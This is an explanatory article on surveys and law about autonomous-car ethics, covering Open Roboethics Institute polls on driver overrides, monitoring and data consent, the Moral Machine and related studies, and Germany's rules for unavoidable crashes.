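The group's next surveys of drivers were much larger because it had found a sponsor. From 2017 the group, now called the Open Roboethics Institute (ORI), worked with the Korea Transport Institute (KOTI), a state research body that funded the project from a four-year South Korean government grant. According to ORI's *Public Opinion Surveys on Self-Driving Cars*, the results were meant to support South Korean policy, and in its first three years the project produced three surveys and a set of interviews on autonomy, privacy and training. ORI also posted data files from a 2020 poll, but its announcement gives no results.

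These studies were about semi-autonomous cars, which drive themselves part of the time but need a human ready to take over. ORI chose these cars partly because they build on familiar features, such as automatic emergency braking. The question of who decides therefore came up in more ordinary situations than the tunnel, usually with some loss of safety involved.

The first survey, Open Roboethics Institute's *Changing Roles and Responsibilities*, covered 1,252 people in the United States and 500 in South Korea in 2017. One question was whether a driver should be able to override a car that brakes by itself to avoid a collision, for example by stepping on the gas pedal, even if this makes a collision more likely. Among Americans, 49% said yes, compared with 36% of South Koreans. If both groups were random samples, the margin of error on that 13-point gap would be about 5 points. For a car that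 moves out of the way to avoid being hit from behind, 49% of Americans and 43% of South Koreans wanted an override, a gap only just larger than that margin.

ORI overstated these results. It wrote that the majority of Americans preferred the driver to take over, but only 49% did. It also wrote that South Koreans generally thought humans should not intervene, yet it reported that almost 40% of them were unsure about emergency braking. Since another 36% wanted an override, only about a quarter can have opposed one, so South Koreans seem undecided on that question.

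One of Lin's cases gives a good reason for wanting an override. Your car has stopped to let some children cross when a truck approaches from behind. The car turns out of the way to spare you a minor injury, and the truck drives on into the children. A driver who had seen them would want to keep the car where it was. But Lin also cites simulator studies in which distracted drivers needed up to 40 seconds to understand their surroundings. A typical accident allows one or two seconds, so an override would be of little use to a driver who was reading.

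Overriding a safety feature can also endanger someone else. In another ORI question, the car steers back to avoid a cyclist the driver has not noticed, and overriding it would put the cyclist at risk. The child in the tunnel raises the same difficulty for Millar.

ORI then asked about software updates, which let manufacturers influence how a car behaves long after they have sold it. One imaginary owner, Joe, delays safety updates until he can see whether they make cars safer. Another, Tom, refuses them because he is in a rush to get to work. Most people in both countries thought Joe should be allowed to refuse, although South Koreans tended to want a time limit.

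Opinion differed more on whether an independent programmer should be able to distribute a free fix for a security flaw before the manufacturer does, with 46% of South Koreans in favour and 48% of Americans against. When ORI added an accident involving a car with such a fix, respondents disagreed about who should pay, though they chose the owner and his insurer most often.

The second survey asked how much a car should be able to monitor its driver. In Open Roboethics Institute's *Internal Sensors* (2018), 64% of American respondents supported mandatory internal sensors in semi-autonomous cars, compared with 49% for cars that people drive themselves. Of the 1,443 people ORI recruited, 1,374 agreed to take part. ORI reported a margin of error of 3 points but did not explain how it recruited them, so readers can't tell how well that margin applies.

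ORI thought the 15-point difference was curious, since if manually driven cars are less safe, there should be more reason to monitor their drivers. It suggested that people expect less privacy in a semi-autonomous car. The stories that came with the questions suggest a simpler explanation, that drivers need more reminding to pay attention when the car encourages them to stop. In both stories, a driver is texting and hits a pedestrian, but the driver of the semi-autonomous car is bored because the car has been doing most of the driving, and the car also fails to detect the pedestrian.

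Most respondents also supported making it illegal to fool the sensors, whether a camera with a photograph of an attentive driver (66%) or a pressure sensor with a clamp on the steering wheel (67%). Under Millar's test, designers should give users more control as the potential harm increases, but these respondents wanted to give the driver less, presumably because the harm would fall on other people.

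However, when ORI described a buyer who must agree to let the manufacturer store and use all the car's data to improve its safety features, 72% of respondents said the buyer should be able to refuse. A right to refuse is compatible with mandatory sensors, because a sensor can warn a driver without sending anything to the manufacturer. The data question is also much closer to medical consent than the tunnel problem is, since the privacy at stake is mostly the buyer's own. Refusal harms others less directly, by leaving the manufacturer with less data to make its cars safer if many buyers refuse.

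ORI's interviews with 23 Canadian drivers suggest that some people do not particularly want the control that the 2017 survey asked about. Open Roboethics Institute's *Public Perception and Ethics of Implementing Cars with Automated Features* (2018) reports that many of the drivers did not want to take over once an automated feature had activated. Some doubted that a human could react in time, and others were happy to give up control if it made them and other people safer. ORI found most of its interviewees through social media and word of mouth, and 14 of the 23 were 35 or younger, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common this view is. They do show that people can have considered reasons for declining an override, and a yes-or-no question cannot capture those reasons.

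The interviewees also worried about how a car would hand control back to them, and found it hard to say who would be responsible for a crash while control was shared. They generally accepted the use of driving data to improve safety, but its use by the police or in crash investigations distressed them. Yet it may be impossible to determine who was responsible for a crash without a record of whether the car or the driver was in control.

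## Press coverage, larger surveys and the law since 2014

In August 2014, Stokes reported that the tunnel problem had attracted hundreds of thousands of readers and commenters online. That figure measures interest in the thought experiment and doesn't make the results of ORi's poll, which 113 people answered, any more reliable.

### Coverage of the poll

Student newspapers in Vancouver reported on the poll in June 2014. The Peak's *University Briefs* (2014), from Simon Fraser University, drew on a story in The Ubyssey, the student paper at the University of British Columbia. It describes the dilemma and reports that a new poll had appeared every two weeks since April, but it gives no results. It attributes the polls to Moon's university laboratory, without naming ORi, and says she hoped to gauge public opinion, although readers of a robotics website are a poor sample of the public.

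Millar brought the poll to a wider readership with an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. The science news site Phys.org carried it on 1 August 2014, and City Monitor also republished it. The article, *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child's life?* (Millar, 2014), repeats his case against paternalism by design and mentions "a recent poll" in one sentence, with a link to ORi's results. Millar writes that the poll suggests designers who assume moral authority risk making technology that is less ethical or, "if not that, certainly less trustworthy".

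ORi asked who should decide, and 12% chose manufacturers or designers. It did not ask whether people would trust or ride in a car whose designers had made the decision. Some respondents mentioned trust in their written reasons, but one of them worried that people would not trust cars that failed to put their passengers first, and a designer could address that worry by programming every car to go straight.

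Millar's prediction about trust is still plausible, because people who don't want designers to decide may well trust them less if they decide anyway. But "certainly" is too strong, and the claim about ethics does not follow from a poll. The article also leaves out the third of respondents who preferred lawmakers. It concludes that drivers ought to answer these questions, and a reader who did not follow the link could easily think the poll supported that.

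ORi's results attracted some attention again in 2016. ORi's copy of the Robohub results post lists seven pingbacks, which are automatic notices that another website has linked to a page, but they probably come from only two stories. Five date from 23 June 2016 and appear to come from copies of a single story, "Kill the pedestrian or the passenger?" The other two, from 28 June 2016 and February 2017, share a headline about buying a car programmed to kill you for the greater good.

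The new interest probably came from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), which the journal Science published that week. ORi's poll would have been background to that news. Griffin (2016), in *People want self-driving cars to value passenger safety over pedestrians, study says* for PBS NewsHour, and New Atlas both covered the study without mentioning the poll.

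### Whether crash dilemmas are a distraction

Some specialists already thought these dilemmas were getting too much attention. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal expert on autonomous driving then at Stanford Law School, made this case in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015). He had used a similar dilemma himself in early 2012 to argue that engineers should not presume there is always a single right choice. By late 2014, the question he heard most from journalists, regulators and academics was whom a car should kill. An influential working group he belonged to had even briefly listed the trolley problem as one of the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles.

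Smith thinks the fundamental ethical question is how safe these cars must be before companies may sell them. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year. Automation could eventually reduce that number, but there will be fatal mistakes before it does, so regulators have to balance caution against urgency. He expects dilemmas to be very rare, because a careful car will avoid most of them and can often brake in time to reduce the harm in the rest. Volvo took a similar position in 2016, telling New Atlas that a sufficiently cautious car would avoid dangerous situations and the ethical problems they bring.

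Smith also doubts that a car could have enough information to carry out a detailed ethical choice. It may have no way to tell how many people are in the next vehicle, what another driver is about to do or how much harm a manoeuvre will cause. He would rather give it general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding humans, avoiding obstacles and staying in its lane, and accept some failures so that the larger benefits arrive sooner.

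One reply is that rare crashes will still happen. Rahwan gave New Atlas the example of a truck that drops its cargo on the road. An autonomous car behind it can brake but may not stop in time, and swerving might endanger other cars or people on the sidewalk. Bonnefon and colleagues add that even unlikely events are bound to occur once there are millions of these cars, and that programmers need a rule for them whether or not they do. According to Robohub, Lin argued similarly in 2014 that designing a crash algorithm is an ethical matter however rarely a car uses it.

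The rarity of such cases matters even less to Millar's argument, because he uses the tunnel to ask who has authority over a design. The same question applies to Smith's general rules. At the tunnel, a rule to avoid humans favours hitting the wall and a rule to stay in the lane favours going straight, so the car's behaviour depends on how heavily each rule is weighted. If engineers choose the weights, they decide what the car does in the tunnel, perhaps without having considered that case.

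Smith is more convincing about priorities. A regulator with limited time could probably save many more lives by working out how safe autonomous cars need to be than by debating the tunnel problem. Millar's argument doesn't require delaying the cars until the dilemma is resolved.

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) separately objects that researchers misapply philosophical thought experiments when they use them to validate a machine's ethical decisions. This would count against scoring cars by what they do in the tunnel problem, but it has little force against Millar, who thinks the problem has no correct answer.

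### Larger surveys of the same dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. They excluded anyone who failed an easy question about the scene they had just considered, typically about 10% of each sample. Science News' *Moral dilemma could put brakes on driverless cars* gives the total as 1,928 people.

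| Survey | People | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Sacrificing one passenger to save ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved for one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car that would sacrifice them and a relative, or one that protects its passengers | Median likelihood 19 and 50 out of 100 |
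| 4 | 267 | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people | Median of 50 points out of 100 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | A law enforcing such sacrifices | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with or without such a law | Median likelihood 21 with the law, 59 without |

In the second survey, the case closest to the tunnel problem had one pedestrian, and 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger, compared with 36% who chose to swerve in ORi's poll. Some of the difference is probably because the victim in the tunnel is a child, and some of ORi's respondents chose to swerve while believing the car could slow down in time. Mechanical Turk workers don't necessarily represent the American public either. But the two groups were recruited in very different ways and both mostly opposed the sacrifice, so ORi's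 result was probably not just peculiar to people who read about robots.

The study is better known for finding that participants rated a self-sacrificing car highly for morality and were happy for other people to have one, but were much less keen to own one themselves. The press sometimes oversimplified this finding. Griffin reported that a majority of the 2,000 subjects picked cars that would protect them over pedestrians, but the purchase questions produced median ratings from separate samples, and even the protective car in the third survey scored only 50.

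This gap is a problem for letting users set their cars' ethics, an idea that Lin and Millar both discussed in Wired in 2014. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), a review of ethics in connected devices, notes that if everyone chooses a selfish setting, society might end up worse off than if everyone had to use the setting that minimises harm.

Suppose a crash involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and you are equally likely to be any of the eleven. Your chance of dying is 10 in 11 if every car protects its passenger, and 1 in 11 if every car minimises deaths. But whatever other owners choose, you are safer as a passenger if your own car protects you. Each owner therefore has a reason to choose that setting, even though everyone is in more danger if all owners do.

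In the tunnel problem, the same calculation gives 1 in 2 under either setting, because one person dies in both cases. The argument therefore gives lawmakers no reason to forbid a selfish setting there. The equal number of deaths also helps explain why the tunnel problem is a poor case for finding the gap, because most people do not approve of sacrificing the passenger to save only one pedestrian.

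Like ORi, Bonnefon and colleagues name consumers, manufacturers and the government as the possible decision-makers. Their participants mostly disliked the idea of a law that enforced sacrifice, and the researchers warn that such a law could put people off safer cars and so lead to more deaths than it prevented. Kurt Gray, a psychologist quoted by Science News, expected accidents to decline even if every autonomous car protected its passengers, because the cars would not speed, drive drunk or text.

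These results are consistent with ORi's finding that 33% of respondents wanted lawmakers to decide. Participants in the 2015 surveys were judging one particular law. Someone could want lawmakers to decide and also hope that the law would require cars to protect their passengers.

The same three researchers then worked on a much larger project, the Moral Machine, with a team led by Edmond Awad at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In this online game, a runaway autonomous car was about to hit pedestrians, and the player decided who died. In some scenarios, the car could instead hit a concrete barrier, killing the people inside. The team reported the results in Nature in October 2018. According to Scientific American, about 2.3 million people played nearly 40 million scenarios between June 2016 and the end of 2017.

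Moral Machine players strongly preferred saving children to saving older people, although this preference was weaker in Europe and North America than in Latin America, and weakest in Asia. They also mildly preferred saving pedestrians to saving passengers, whereas most of ORi's respondents chose to save the passenger. This may be partly because ORi put its respondents inside the car. The players' strong preference for law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers may also help explain the difference. They would have wanted to save the child in the tunnel problem because of her age, but might have held it against her that she ran into the road.

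Although the game had many players, they were not typical of the public. Among the half million who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, men outnumbered women three to one and the most common age was 18. The team argued that the players were still broadly representative of their countries, because differences between countries' answers correlated with measures such as income and inequality. That is some evidence that the comparisons between countries are meaningful, but it cannot show that older people or women would have given the same answers overall.

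The technology ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe said the game had a fatal shortcoming because players knew exactly what would happen, while real drivers do not. Lin replied that most scientific experiments are artificial, and that this one let people work through questions of principle, such as whether the number of victims matters. The philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick argued in George Mason University's *When it comes to driverless cars, internet survey shouldn't influence policy* (2018) that such a survey should not guide policy. Millar takes a similar view of his own poll, denying that popularity can give a designer moral authority.

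The preference for the young may also depend on the options people are given. In the 2025 experiment by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, participants in most cases chose an option that ignored the victims' age, gender and status, which the Moral Machine did not offer. Their result suggests that many people who spare the child in a forced choice would be content with a car that ignored age.

### What lawmakers have decided

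In 2016 the California Department of Motor Vehicles would not tell New Atlas whether unavoidable crashes had come up while it was drafting its rules for autonomous cars. Germany addressed such crashes directly. Its transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people, including philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, who spent ten months on the subject, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Udo di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. He and the minister presented the final report on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). The report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 guidelines.

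The commission came close to Millar's view that no answer fits every case. Futurism's *Germany Drafts World's First Ethical Guidelines for Self-Driving Cars* quotes its conclusion that a decision between one human life and another depends on the specific situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people affected, and so cannot "be clearly standardized". Millar infers from a similar premise that the passenger should decide, but one could equally accept the premise and leave the dilemma unresolved.

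The commission did rule out some answers. Cars must not distinguish between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, according to a summary of the guidelines by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, told TUM that a car that must hit either a child or an older person should not decide by age. This rule conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine. It also excludes a reason some of ORi's respondents gave, that the child in the tunnel had more years left to live.

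Under another guideline, which may be more relevant to the tunnel problem, people involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. A commentator at Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center asked whether passengers always count as involved, in which case cars might have to put bystanders first. Some of ORi's respondents reasoned similarly, saying that passengers accept a risk contract by getting in. Even on that reading, the guideline may not require the car to hit the wall. A child who runs in front of a car may no longer count as uninvolved, and it is debatable whether a car that cannot stop is sacrificing her.

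German law now includes the ban on weighing personal characteristics. Parliament added rules for cars that need no driver to the Road Traffic Act in 2021. Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the text of that Act as amended to May 2026, requires such a car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
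- If it cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must consider their importance and give the highest priority to human life.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

These conditions do not settle the tunnel problem. There is one life on each side, so giving priority to human life favours neither the child nor the passenger, and the child's age cannot count. The provision does not specify whether being inside the car is a personal characteristic. If it is, the car cannot favour its passenger for that reason, and braking in its lane might be the natural default. If it isn't, the manufacturer seems to have some choice, although it must declare that the car meets the Act's requirements and the car needs official approval. Of ORi's three deciders, lawmakers therefore set the limits, and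 manufacturers mostly decide what remains.

Passengers get very little say in a crash. They must be able to switch off the autonomous driving at any time, but the car then brings itself to a stop in as safe a place as possible. A human supervisor can propose another manoeuvre when the car is stuck, but the car must refuse any that would endanger someone. The Act does require settings that let the car's keeper choose how the software stores and transmits data from autonomous driving. German lawmakers have thus required user choice over privacy, where the keeper has the most at stake, but not over crashes that could kill somebody else.

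The Act gives people more control in automated cars that still have a driver, who must be able to override or switch off the system at any time. The driver in the tunnel problem could in theory turn the wheel, but a driver who has legally turned away from the traffic is unlikely to understand the situation in the second or two before a crash.

The 2023 text of the Act from the Bundesministerium der Justiz required driverless cars to have a German operating permit. By May 2026, the Act also accepted a type approval under a 2022 European Union regulation or a comparable approval. The technical requirements remain a separate condition, so the Act still requires a car with European approval to meet the German rule on unavoidable crashes.
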